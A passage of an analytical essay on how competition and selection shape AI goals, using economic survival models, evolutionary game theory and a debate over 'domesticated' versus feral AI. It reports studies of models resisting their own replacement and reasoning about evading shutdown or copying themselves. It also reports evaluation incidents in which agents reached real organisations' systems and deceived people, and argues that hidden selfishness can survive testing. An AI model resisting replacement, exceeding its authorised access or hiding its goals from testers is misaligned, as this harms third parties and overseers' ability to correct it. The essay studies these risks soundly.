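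The differences between developers also don't look stable. Grok 4 was the most stubborn model in Palisade's tests, while Grok 4.6 was among the most obedient here. The tests differ too much to compare their percentages directly, but a buyer who chose or avoided a developer based on the 2025 ranking would have had little reason to expect the 2026 one.

### Keeping the model and changing its position

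Few studies change what a single model has to gain. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) come close in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*. The researchers asked each model to judge the same software upgrade twice, first as the system the upgrade would replace and then as the newcomer. The test scores were the same both times, and the newcomer's average score was always higher, by up to five percentage points. A model showed self-preservation bias if it rejected the upgrade in the first role and recommended it in the second.

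Of 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and a fast version of Grok 4 had the highest, 77.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of 26.7% was close to the 25% that a model would score by tossing a coin, but it doesn't seem to have been answering at random. A model tossing a coin would argue against itself in both roles as often as it argued for itself in both, and Migliarini and colleagues say that models arguing against themselves in both roles was extremely rare.

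The models were therefore responding to their position, but perhaps not out of self-preservation. They may have reversed because they argue for whichever side they are given, as a lawyer does for a client. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the model to speak for a company that sells the old system. It would then have a side to defend, but its own existence would not be at stake. If the bias stayed as strong, defending an assigned role would explain it.

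The bias was strongest when the successor's lead was under two percentage points, where a model could argue that switching wasn't worthwhile. It was weaker when the prompt described the successor as a continuation of the model, and when models reasoned for longer. Qwen3-30B reversed itself 76.6% of the time in its ordinary version and 33.2% in the version trained to reason. If a model's goal is to give good advice about the upgrade, better reasoning should make it ignore its role. The drop is therefore compatible with the expectation that better planners agree more on means such as self-preservation, but it doesn't show what longer reasoning would do for an AI whose goal really did depend on staying in use.

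Scores again vary between models from the same developer. GPT-5.1-Chat scored 20.3% and GPT-5.2-Chat scored 61.3%. A company that used GPT-5.1-Chat to check another AI would have needed to retest after updating to GPT-5.2-Chat.

### Changing the values or the stage of training

In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the values of agents that all ran on the same model, GPT-4o. They placed 25 agents in a simulated community with three factories. Each agent had to use up some resources every day to stay alive, and could earn resources at a factory, give them to other agents, or attack other agents. The researchers used prompts to strengthen or remove one human value at a time. The population quickly collapsed when they removed benevolence and was stable when they strengthened it. Removing respect for tradition led to a brief boom, while changing the value placed on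 conformity made little difference.

Every agent needed the same resources, but communities running the same model fared very differently depending on their values. The researchers also link deception and power-seeking among the agents to getting certain values wrong. This is evidence that variety in values can matter even when the underlying model is the same. But telling an agent to be benevolent is close to telling it to share. The convergence argument is strongest for goals like making paperclips or proving a theorem, which imply nothing about how to treat others. A better test of that argument would be to run the same simulation with a different project for each agent and no instructions about how to treat others.

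Training can change a model's behavior as much as switching to another developer's model does. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, on the same 76 scenarios, which covered topics such as evading shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behavior. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer showed that kind of reasoning.

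| Stage of training | Answers with such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 46.1% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Here the rate of such behavior rose early in reinforcement learning and then fell below where it had started. People often expect this training to make the behavior more common, because it trains a model to succeed at a goal. Two developers who trained the same model but stopped at different points could therefore get rates of 46% and 12%, although neither had tried to give it a different goal.

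The exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of answers from the final version but only 55% of those at the peak. The researchers also limited answers to 1,024 tokens (pieces of words), so a reasoning model that had learned to think for longer might have run out of space before settling on a plan. The scenarios also measure only what a model writes, and a model can write about escaping without trying to escape.

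### When test agents reached real systems

In 2026, agents in several cybersecurity tests took action against real organizations. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Each model had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Each was told it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

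The three Claude models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real in all four of its runs and continued anyway, in two of them because it assumed the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but wrongly decided it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison, and says it found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. This account comes from the models' developer, which says it is discussing an outside review with the evaluation organization METR.

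The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in July 2026 while comparing two simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, some of which involved deceiving real people. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test. The actions were very unevenly distributed among the seven models:

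| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If GPT-5.6 Sol had behaved like Mythos 5, about seven of its 35 runs would have included such actions. But the runs weren't independent, since most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused things it had left behind. AISI also set up some runs incorrectly, so the agent believed it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. The gap between the two models is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

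On August 4, 2026, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* that AISI and a second testing organization had both found Anthropic and OpenAI models trying to compromise outside systems. This doesn't show that other developers' models are safer, because testers give this kind of task to the models they expect to be most capable, and a weaker model may never get far enough to do anything alarming.

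These incidents support one part of the argument, though they don't necessarily show different AIs converging on the same dangerous strategy. AISI says that the agents acted as they did to complete their task, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. An agent with a difficult goal found a way to pursue it that its operators hadn't intended, which is how Bostrom and Omohundro expected trouble to start. Some agents behaved this way even when they had what they needed to succeed as intended, so impossible tasks don't fully explain the behavior.

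But the agents were all assigned nearly the same goal. They had to break into something, so attacking computers was the task itself, not a means shared by unrelated goals. Their developers also train models in similar ways. The incidents are therefore much better evidence of similar models responding to similar tasks than of different goals leading to the same behavior.

In a follow-up experiment, researchers could give the same models two kinds of task in a sealed network with simulated people: breaking into computers and something from another field, such as arranging deliveries for a warehouse. Each task would have a hard and an easy version. If Mythos 5 deceived people to finish both hard tasks but neither easy one, deception would look like a means that it adopts for different goals. If it deceived people only when breaking into computers, the cause would more likely be something about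 that kind of test.

### One goal and several styles of play

The clearest evidence of differences between developers' models comes from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of this game. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After every round, the match has a fixed chance of ending.

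Models from OpenAI and Google played against ten well-known strategies, such as Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Anthropic's Claude joined them for the last tournament. Every model received the same prompt, which told it to get the highest total score it could, so they all had the same goal. Across almost 32,000 decisions, the models developed recognizable styles. Google's Gemini models exploited opponents who kept cooperating and punished those who defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores. Claude quickly returned to cooperation after either side defected. In one tournament, Gemini drove out OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals.

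Whether such differences would survive an increase in skill depends on how many good strategies the game allows. Take an opponent who cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever. If the chance of ending after each round is q, a match lasts 1/q rounds on average. Always cooperating earns 3/q points, while always defecting earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, or 4 + 1/q in all. (This ignores the tournaments' limit of 30 rounds.)

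| Chance that the match ends after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 points | 14 points |
| 25% | 12 points | 8 points |
| 75% | 4 points | 5.3 points |

In the short matches, defecting is the better choice, so a model that cooperates falls short of its assigned goal. Better models with the same goal should defect, which would make their styles more alike. In the long matches, the best choice depends on the opponent. Cooperating works better against the opponent used here, but defecting earns more against one that always cooperates. Against a mix of opponents, a ruthless player and a forgiving one can do about equally well, so some variety in style could last.

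The evidence for stable styles is still thin. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the main conditions only once and used small models, such as GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. They also fixed the randomness setting for OpenAI's newer model and for Claude but left Gemini on its default, which could account for part of the difference. Repeating the tournaments with each developer's current models on matched settings would show whether the styles belong to the developers or only to those versions.

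## Estimating what competition removes and what it keeps

Competition can eliminate a behavior even if no AI changes its strategy, as when Gemini drove most of its rivals out of one prisoner's dilemma tournament. The size of the effect depends on how much the behavior slows an AI's growth and how long the competition lasts.

### The cost of spending early

Suppose the paperclip AI and the Riemann AI start with equal resources, which earn 10% per period. The Riemann AI reinvests everything and grows 10% a period. The paperclip AI spends a tenth of its returns on making paperclips, so it grows 9%. After t periods, the paperclip AI's share of the total is

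1.09ᵗ / (1.09ᵗ + 1.10ᵗ)

| Periods | Paperclip AI's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 29% |
| 500 | 1% |

The ratio of the paperclip AI's resources to the Riemann AI's halves about every 76 periods. Making the same estimate for a real behavior requires knowing how much the behavior slows growth and how long a period lasts. People have plenty of time to notice the change and respond if a period is a year, but they may not if it is a day.

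An AI can lose share even as its resources grow. After 100 periods, the paperclip AI has about 5,500 times the resources it started with, and it has spent another 600 times its original resources on clips. It may not matter to the paperclip AI that the Riemann AI has more. Share matters when the two bid for the same power stations, or when one has to defend itself against the other.

Luck can hide a difference in growth for a while. If each AI's growth varies at random with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points per period, the slower-growing paperclip AI will be ahead about a third of the time after ten periods, and about 8% of the time after 100. A judge who ranked the two after ten periods could easily pick the wrong one, and should check whether the ranking holds over a second set of periods.

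An AI can also lose share by doing something that helps everyone. In *On Evolved Values*, the economist Robin Hanson gives the example of building a useful bridge, which may reduce the builder's long-term reproduction relative to others'. If a bridge adds two percentage points to both AIs' growth but building it lowers the builder's by one, the builder grows 11% a period and its rival 12%. After 100 periods the builder holds about 29% of the total, roughly the same share as if it had spent the money on paperclips, although both AIs are far richer than they would have been without the bridge.

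### Expanding first and spending later

The paperclip AI lost ground because it made clips early, but it could have waited. The researcher Carl Shulman made this reply in 2012, using the example of two civilizations spreading through space. One wants to fill the stars with happy people, and the other wants only to expand. The first can expand almost as fast as the second if it puts off creating the happy people until it has reached the most distant galaxies it can. Its probes would have to carry instructions for what to do later, but Shulman estimated that the instructions might slow the probes by only one part in a trillion.

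The same reply applies to the paperclip AI. If it reinvests everything for 100 periods and then turns all its resources into clips, it can spend about 13,800 times what it started with. If it spends a tenth of its returns along the way and the rest at the end, it spends about 6,100 times. By waiting, it makes more than twice as many clips and keeps its share at half until the end. So competition removes early spending but can leave the desire for paperclips intact.

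Competition also removes impatience. Suppose growth is 10% per period and an AI values each additional clip as much as the last. It gains by waiting another period if it values a clip next period at more than 91% (1/1.10) of a clip now. An AI that discounts the future more heavily will spend at once and fall behind.

An AI that followed this rule forever would never make a paperclip, so the reply works only if growth eventually ends. Shulman argued that growth would end because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. A small disadvantage in speed therefore can't compound forever.

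Some goals are harder to postpone than others:

| What the AI wants | Can it wait? | What competition does |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible, whenever it makes them | Yes | Removes early clip-making but can leave the goal |
| Milk as soon as possible | No | Reduces the AI's share |
| Many paperclips, without ever lying | It can put off the clips but not the honesty | Reduces its share if lying pays |
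| A particular forest left standing | Not if a rival might burn it first | Reduces its share if guarding the forest is expensive |
| A thousand paperclips | It can, but it may have little reason to | Reduces its share, perhaps after it has what it wanted |

The third row is the most worrying for people who hope to rely on well-behaved AIs. An AI that respects a limit on its conduct is at a disadvantage in every period, and it can't catch up by being honest later. The size of the disadvantage depends on how much other AIs gain by lying, which people can reduce by detecting and punishing lies.

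Waiting also has risks. If the AI's goal has a 0.1% chance of changing in each period, it has only a 61% chance of lasting 500 periods. Shulman thought digital minds could largely prevent such changes by comparing copies of themselves and correcting errors. An AI that finally stops investing may also be easy for its rivals to attack. In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values have a built-in disadvantage against "locust-like" ones, which favor growth and power for their own sake. One commenter on the talk guessed that leaving locust-like values unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value, but thought much stronger precautions would be necessary if attackers in space have the advantage over defenders.

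Even if waiting works, it makes behavior more uniform. While both AIs reinvest everything, they look identical, as they did in their first month. A judge can look for the hidden difference by asking what each AI does when growth is no longer possible, but an AI that expects the real competition to continue may have reason to hide its answer.

### Selection without anyone intending it

The AIs in Shulman's reply understand the competition and plan around it, but selection can also act on agents that don't understand it. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms survive if they make positive profits, whatever they were trying to do. He imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has gas stations. Anyone who knows this can predict that only the travelers on that road will get far, even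 though none of them chose it for the gas.

AIs that succeed under competition may all use the same strategy and still have different goals, just as the two office assistants did the same filing for different reasons.

A population can change even if none of its members do. Alchian imagined that wages rise and every employer tells a survey that it won't adjust its workforce. The firms that already used less labor now have lower costs than their rivals, so they are more likely to survive, and the average firm ends up using less labor. Similarly, someone who tests ten AIs each year and finds that none has changed could miss a large shift in which ones people use. To catch it, they would have to weight each AI's behavior by how much people use it.

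Alchian also stressed that competition can select only from what somebody tries. A race goes to the fastest runner even if everyone is loafing. If no AI on the market resists shutdown, competition can't spread resistance, however profitable it would be. Supporters of variety can therefore overlook that the more kinds of AI there are, the more likely it is that at least one behaves in a harmful but profitable way, and competition can then spread that behavior.

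Firms that don't know what works tend to copy whatever successful firms have in common. Alchian thought this helps explain why surviving firms look alike. Copying can also create variety, because a firm that copies badly may stumble on something better. But copying spreads a useful behavior only if the imitators can tell what made the firm successful. If they copy a leader's logo but not the accounting that made it successful, the accounting isn't passed on, so it doesn't meet Lewontin's condition of heredity.

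Long survival doesn't prove that a strategy is good, either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, each with one player who had been ahead the whole time by luck alone. Anyone judging an AI that has led its market for years should therefore find out how many others started, because a larger field makes it more likely that one would last that long by luck.

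### Patience and accurate beliefs

In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) showed mathematically that only patience and beliefs determine which traders survive in a complete market, which is one where traders can make a contract on any event that might affect them. For example, someone who fears a drought can buy a contract that pays out if there is one.

Their companion paper, *The Market Organism* (2006), combines patience and beliefs into one number, the survival index. For trader i it is

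sᵢ = log βᵢ − Σ ρ log(ρ/ρᵢ)

The discount factor βᵢ measures patience, as γ did in Turner and colleagues' theorems. The sum over all possible events measures how wrong the trader's beliefs are. In it, ρ is an event's true probability and ρᵢ is the trader's estimate, so the sum is zero if every estimate is correct. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning its consumption falls toward zero.

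Suppose two AIs have accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility, so that doubling their consumption is always worth the same amount to them, but their discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98. The ratio of the less patient AI's consumption to the other's is multiplied by 0.98/0.99 each period. After 500 periods it has fallen to (0.98/0.99)⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of its initial level. The less patient AI voluntarily gave up future income because it preferred to consume more at the start.

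This is close to the reinvestment example. A trader with logarithmic utility consumes 1% of its wealth each period if its discount factor is 0.99, and 2% if it is 0.98. The survival index also accounts for what traders lose by being wrong.

AIs with less accurate beliefs lose wealth through bets. Suppose two equally rich AIs with logarithmic utility and the same discount factor trade contracts on whether a chip factory will open on time. The first AI puts the chance at 60% and the second at 50%. In *The Market Organism*, the market price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so a contract that pays 1 if the factory opens on time costs 0.55. If it does, the first AI's share of the wealth rises from 50% to 54.5% (0.5 × 0.60/0.55). If it doesn't, the share falls to 44.4%. If the true chance is 50%, the losses slightly outweigh the gains, and over many such bets the first AI's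 wealth shrinks relative to the second's by about 2% per bet on average.

Blume and Easley point out that this is the same arithmetic as Bayes's rule for updating beliefs. Wealth moves between traders as a statistician's confidence moves between hypotheses, so the market seems to behave as if it were learning the truth, even if no trader learns anything.

Patience can make up for some error. These four AIs bet on events whose true chance is 50%:

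| AI | Discount factor | Its estimate of the chance | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 50% | −0.010 |
| B | 0.99 | 55% | −0.015 |
| C | 0.98 | 50% | −0.020 |
| D | 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 |

If all four compete, only A survives. Without A, the survivor is B, which is patient but has inaccurate beliefs, and C disappears even though its beliefs are perfectly accurate. Prices then settle at B's mistaken estimate of 55%. The last surviving AI can therefore have inaccurate beliefs, which an observer could discover by comparing its forecasts with what happens.

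The index doesn't include what the traders want to do with their wealth. If the paperclip AI and the Riemann AI are equally patient and have the same beliefs, neither drives out the other. This supports Shulman's reply, but the result requires that the total resources in the economy not grow too quickly. It also requires that each trader always want more, value each extra unit less than the one before, and be desperate to avoid having nothing. The result therefore doesn't cover an AI that wants only a thousand paperclips, or one that values every paperclip equally.

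### Goals that lead to ruinous bets

An AI that values every clip equally can favor bets that will probably ruin it. Suppose it can repeatedly stake any part of its resources on a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it. Each unit staked returns 1.2 units on average, so the AI stakes everything every time. After ten rounds, it has only a 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of having anything left. An AI with logarithmic utility would stake a fifth of its resources each time, and its resources would typically grow by about 2% a round.

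This isn't a mistake given the first AI's goal. Its rare winning streaks are so large that its average result is over six times what it started with, compared with about one and a half times for the cautious AI. But in a population of such AIs, a great many would soon lose everything, and the few enormous winners would keep betting. Competition acts here on the final goal, because the form of the goal determines how much the AI will risk.

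Some economic theory shows a similar effect. *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) summarizes a 1992 model by Blume and Easley in which all traders save at the same rate. The market in that model favors traders with logarithmic utility and accurate beliefs, and it can remove rational traders who have accurate beliefs but the wrong attitude to risk. In the 2006 model, traders choose how much to save, and attitude to risk no longer affects survival among traders who meet the model's conditions. Before relying on either result, a judge should find out whether the AIs control their own saving.

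### When traders can't bet on everything

Real markets are incomplete, since nobody sells contracts on most future events. Blume and Easley found that their conclusions can fail in such markets, and that what traders want can affect whether they survive.

The reason is easiest to see with mistaken beliefs. An AI that overestimates the chance of the chip factory opening on time loses wealth only if somebody can bet against it. Without a contract on the factory, it may lose nothing. Coury and Sciubba prove that some wrong beliefs can always survive in incomplete markets. They also construct economies in which a trader with wrong beliefs survives and still influences prices, even though another trader is more patient and has correct beliefs.

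A trader like this could survive if its two faults cancel out. For instance, an impatient AI would normally spend too much, but if it also greatly overestimates the risk of a bad year, it may save as much as a patient one. Correcting its beliefs would make it spend more, and it might then fail to survive. So correcting one fault can make an AI less likely to survive, and anyone who assessed its patience and accuracy separately would miss this.

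Missing markets can therefore preserve variety that complete markets would remove, but they can also endanger goals that would otherwise survive. For example, if an AI can't insure against losing its only data center, its survival may depend on how much risk its goal leads it to take. AIs may lack access to even basic markets. An AI that can't own property or borrow can't save, however patient it is, so its survival depends on what its owners and customers want.

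### Losing what people value

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes futures in which competition keeps producing complex and intelligent agents but gradually removes everything people care about. He imagines human minds running on computers, where they can copy themselves and compete for work. In one scenario, they save effort by handing more and more of their thinking to standard modules, until perhaps nobody conscious remains. In another, the minds remain conscious but work all the time, because competition has removed humor, love, art and play.

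People have kept their hobbies through a long history of natural selection. Bostrom suggests that some may have survived because they are hard to fake and so show off a person's abilities, as a peacock's tail does. Hobbies would lose that advantage if future minds could prove their abilities more easily.

Shulman's reply helps only partly. An agent that wants the stars to be full of happy people can work without rest now and create them later, but someone who values friendship as part of daily life can't go without it for 500 periods and then have it all at once. Competition may therefore keep agents with long-range projects and remove those who care mostly about how they live in the meantime. Much of what Bostrom fears losing could come back if the winning agents want happy people to exist, but not if they all want paperclips.

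Bostrom proposes changing which behavior succeeds. In the reinvestment example, a tax that cut the Riemann AI's growth from 10% to 9% would stop the paperclip AI's share from falling. But the tax would have to cover every serious competitor, because any untaxed AI would keep growing at 10% and eventually overtake both. Bostrom concludes that, under some conditions, only a globally coordinated policy could prevent the loss. Such a policy could require a singleton, so keeping competition from eroding what people value might mean giving up the balance among rivals.

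### Niches and separate markets

Competition can leave more than one survivor. Under the biological principle of competitive exclusion, two kinds of organism can't coexist indefinitely if they depend on the same limited resource in the same way and conditions stay constant. Any difference in growth compounds, as it did for the two AIs. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, on the same food, and one drove out the other. When he paired the losing species with a third that fed mainly at the bottom of the tube, both survived.

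A niche is a set of conditions or customers in which one kind of agent does better than its rivals. Suppose 60% of the customers for AI assistants are law firms and 40% are hospitals. One assistant grows 10% per period among law firms and 9% among hospitals, and a second assistant does the reverse. If each starts with half of both markets, then after 500 periods the first has about 99% of the law firms and the second has about 99% of the hospitals. Someone who saw only total sales would see the first assistant's share rise from 50% to 60% and might predict that it would take over completely, but sales broken down by type of customer would show that each assistant is taking over only one market.

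Niches preserve the differences that customers care about. A legal assistant will know about contracts and a medical one about drug doses, but neither niche rewards accepting shutdown. If assistants that ignore interruptions finish more work in both law firms and hospitals, competition will favor ignoring interruptions in both. Anyone estimating what competition keeps should therefore check whether the niches reward different behavior in the situation of concern, such as a shutdown request, and not only how many niches there are.

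Laws, languages and trade restrictions can also keep markets apart. They stop an AI that wins in one country from replacing the AIs in another, but the same behavior can still win in both. If two countries each reward the fastest assistant, they may end up with different brands that are equally reckless. Separation can end suddenly. If a new assistant grows 11% a period among both law firms and hospitals, it will drive out both specialists.

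Changing conditions can preserve variety even without niches. In Alchian's example, if the gasoline moves to another road, some of the stranded travelers can drive on. Similarly, if the paperclip AI and the Riemann AI grow at 10% and 9% per period and swap rates every 50 periods, neither's share falls below about 39%, and they are level again every 100 periods. But this works only if the losing kind still exists when conditions change. A company that deletes an unpopular model can't benefit from it when demand for its strengths returns.

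### Hawks and doves

Variety can also last among agents that want exactly the same thing. The standard example is the hawk-dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 to explain why animals often avoid serious fights. Two agents want a prize worth 2. A hawk fights for it, and a dove gives way to a hawk. Two hawks fight until one wins the prize and the other suffers an injury worth −4. Each hawk is equally likely to win, so its average payoff from a fight is (2 − 4)/2, or −1. Two doves share the prize.

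| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk gets | −1 | 2 |
| Dove gets | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction h of the population plays hawk, a hawk gets 2 − 3h on average and a dove gets 1 − h. With 25% hawks, hawks average 1.25 and doves 0.75, so hawks become more common. With 75% hawks, hawks average −0.25 and doves 0.25, so hawks become rarer. The two do equally well when half the population plays hawk, and the population tends to return to this mixture after a disturbance.

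This is frequency dependence, since each strategy does better when it is rare. The agents all have the same goal, yet their behavior has 1 bit of entropy. Someone who saw half the AIs in a group fight and half give way might wrongly conclude that they had different goals. Offering each AI the same prize with no rival present could show that they all want it.

The mixture can also take two forms. Half the AIs might always fight, or every AI might fight at random half the time. The average behavior is the same, but in the second case there is only one kind of AI, so replacing one with another changes nothing. Running each AI several times against the same opponent shows which form the mixture takes.

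Another strategy makes the variety disappear in a different way. If every AI fights when it reached the prize first and gives way otherwise, nobody is injured, and each AI averages 1. A hawk or a dove in this population would average only 0.5, so neither can spread. At every meeting one AI stands its ground and the other backs down, but both are following the same rule. If each AI were tested as the first to arrive, they would all behave identically.

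A lasting mixture isn't necessarily good for anyone in it. At the half-and-half equilibrium each agent averages 0.5, while agents in an all-dove population would average 1. That population wouldn't last, because a single hawk would get 2 at every meeting.

When a strategy works better as it becomes more common, competition reduces variety. If AIs trade mainly with others that use the same data format, whichever format gets ahead early will tend to take over, even if it is slightly worse. Several formats may last in groups that rarely trade with one another, but each group ends up using only one.

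The share of hawks at equilibrium also depends on the harm from losing a fight. It equals the value of the prize divided by that harm, or 2/4 in the example. If the harm falls to 2.5, hawks make up 80% of the population. If it falls below 2, a hawk does better than a dove against every opponent, and competition removes the doves. An animal can't undo a serious injury, but an AI might be able to restore itself from a backup after losing a fight, so competition might remove doves among AIs even where it would keep them among animals.

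## Judging whether selection acts on real AI systems

Competition changes a population of AIs only if success affects which ones people keep, copy or imitate. Companies already withdraw unpopular models and build on popular ones, so some selection is taking place. Researchers disagree about who controls it and which traits it favors.

### Competition and domestication

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will favor selfish AIs, meaning AIs that spread at the expense of others, intentionally or not. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply by comparing AI development to dog breeding.

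Hendrycks says that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, heredity and differing success). Boudry and Friederich accept this but think it proves little. Following Godfrey-Smith, they hold that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and they place AI far from the typical Darwinian case. They point out that engineers can redesign a model from scratch instead of waiting for small changes to add up. Engineers also copy ideas from competitors, which mixes lineages, and can predict, at least roughly, what a change will do.

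Hendrycks then says that natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is true where nobody controls breeding. Dog breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. This selective breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it produced meek and obedient animals. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. A domesticated population can still be dangerous, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AIs to kill.

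The argument now depends on what the people who choose between AIs want. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AIs help them beat their rivals, and expects those AIs to be deceptive and to have weak moral constraints. An AI that will break a law when it can get away with it has every option a law-abiding AI has, and some others. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators punished failures. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements that followed helped bankrupt the airline.

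This comparison works best when failures are visible and harm the buyer. Airline passengers choose the airline and are on the plane if it crashes. But if an AI salesman lies to the public, the company that rents it may be satisfied. How well the comparison fits a particular AI therefore depends on who would notice a failure, and whether they have any say in which AI to buy.

Boudry and Friederich mention two other differences. A general-purpose AI can fail in many more ways than a reactor, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. Boudry and Friederich don't think either difference favors selfishness, since breeders managed for millennia without knowing about genes. But because of that ignorance, potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

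A selfish AI might also hide its selfishness from the people doing the selecting. Boudry and Friederich say that this makes the evolutionary argument circular, because the AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. That is a good reply to an argument from evolution alone, but they deliberately leave out instrumental convergence, which could give an AI a reason to hide its goals even if it hadn't evolved to be selfish. For example, the Riemann AI does careful filing to stay in service, and it doesn't need an evolved survival instinct to do so.

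If some selfish AIs hide their selfishness, testing favors them over the openly selfish ones. Suppose that out of 100 AIs, 90 are docile, nine are openly selfish and one is selfish but hides it. A test that removes the nine is worth running, since it cuts the number of selfish AIs from ten to one. But if the owners then copy the survivors and run the same test again, it will find nothing, however many copies of the hidden selfish AI they have made.

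### Breeders and ecosystems

The debate continued in 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) by two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. It distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

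In Tierra, a contained computer simulation of an ecosystem, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time without anyone giving them goals. According to Boudry in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, such simulations have produced parasites, parasites of parasites, and frequency-dependent selection. So AIs wouldn't necessarily become uniform if humans lost control over selection, though some might become parasitic.

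Müller and colleagues think some current methods, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, are moving toward an ecosystem. That system picks an AI agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests the new version. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people choose the programming tests that determine which agents have offspring.

They also disagree about whether breeders can stay in control. Müller and colleagues point out that farmers select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect how easily people can control them, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might. Boudry answers that people have made chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose among chess moves. Agents that can use the internet are a better comparison, and in the cybersecurity tests of 2026 some of them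 reached systems their operators had never meant them to access.

Another dispute about variety concerns openly released models, which anyone can copy and modify. Müller and colleagues say that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, and a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people scrolling. Boudry replies that the dogs and crops of the Middle Ages also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders. He adds that a single selfish type is less likely to take over when breeders want different things. This second point is plausible for traits on which the breeders differ but, as with niches, not for traits that all of them reward.

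Both sides expect that AIs would be hard to eliminate if they went feral. Müller and colleagues compare imperfect control to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Boudry accepts this but expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won. A reader of Boudry's essay added that feral dogs still behave much like pets because breeders shaped their ancestors. AIs bred to be docile might also stay docile for some time after escaping.

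In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appealed to the precautionary principle, which says that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They also argued that AIs already learn to deceive in training, and that people will have to judge complex AIs by their outward behavior. Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that caution can also cause deaths, as when fear of nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel. He says that judging by outward behavior is nothing new, because breeders have always done it. He also says that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving people, because its future copies don't depend on whether it fools anyone.

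That last point is hard to reconcile with his earlier essay, where he says that developers select against deception by retraining models that behave deceptively. If they do, people still control the process, but they can act only on the deception they catch, so a model's successors depend partly on whether anyone noticed its deception.

Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AIs. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want human control over AI reproduction to be centralized and complete. If having many breeders with different aims helps to keep AIs different, putting one authority in charge of all copying could make them more alike, unless it only licensed copies and left the designs to others.

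### Two markets for arithmetic

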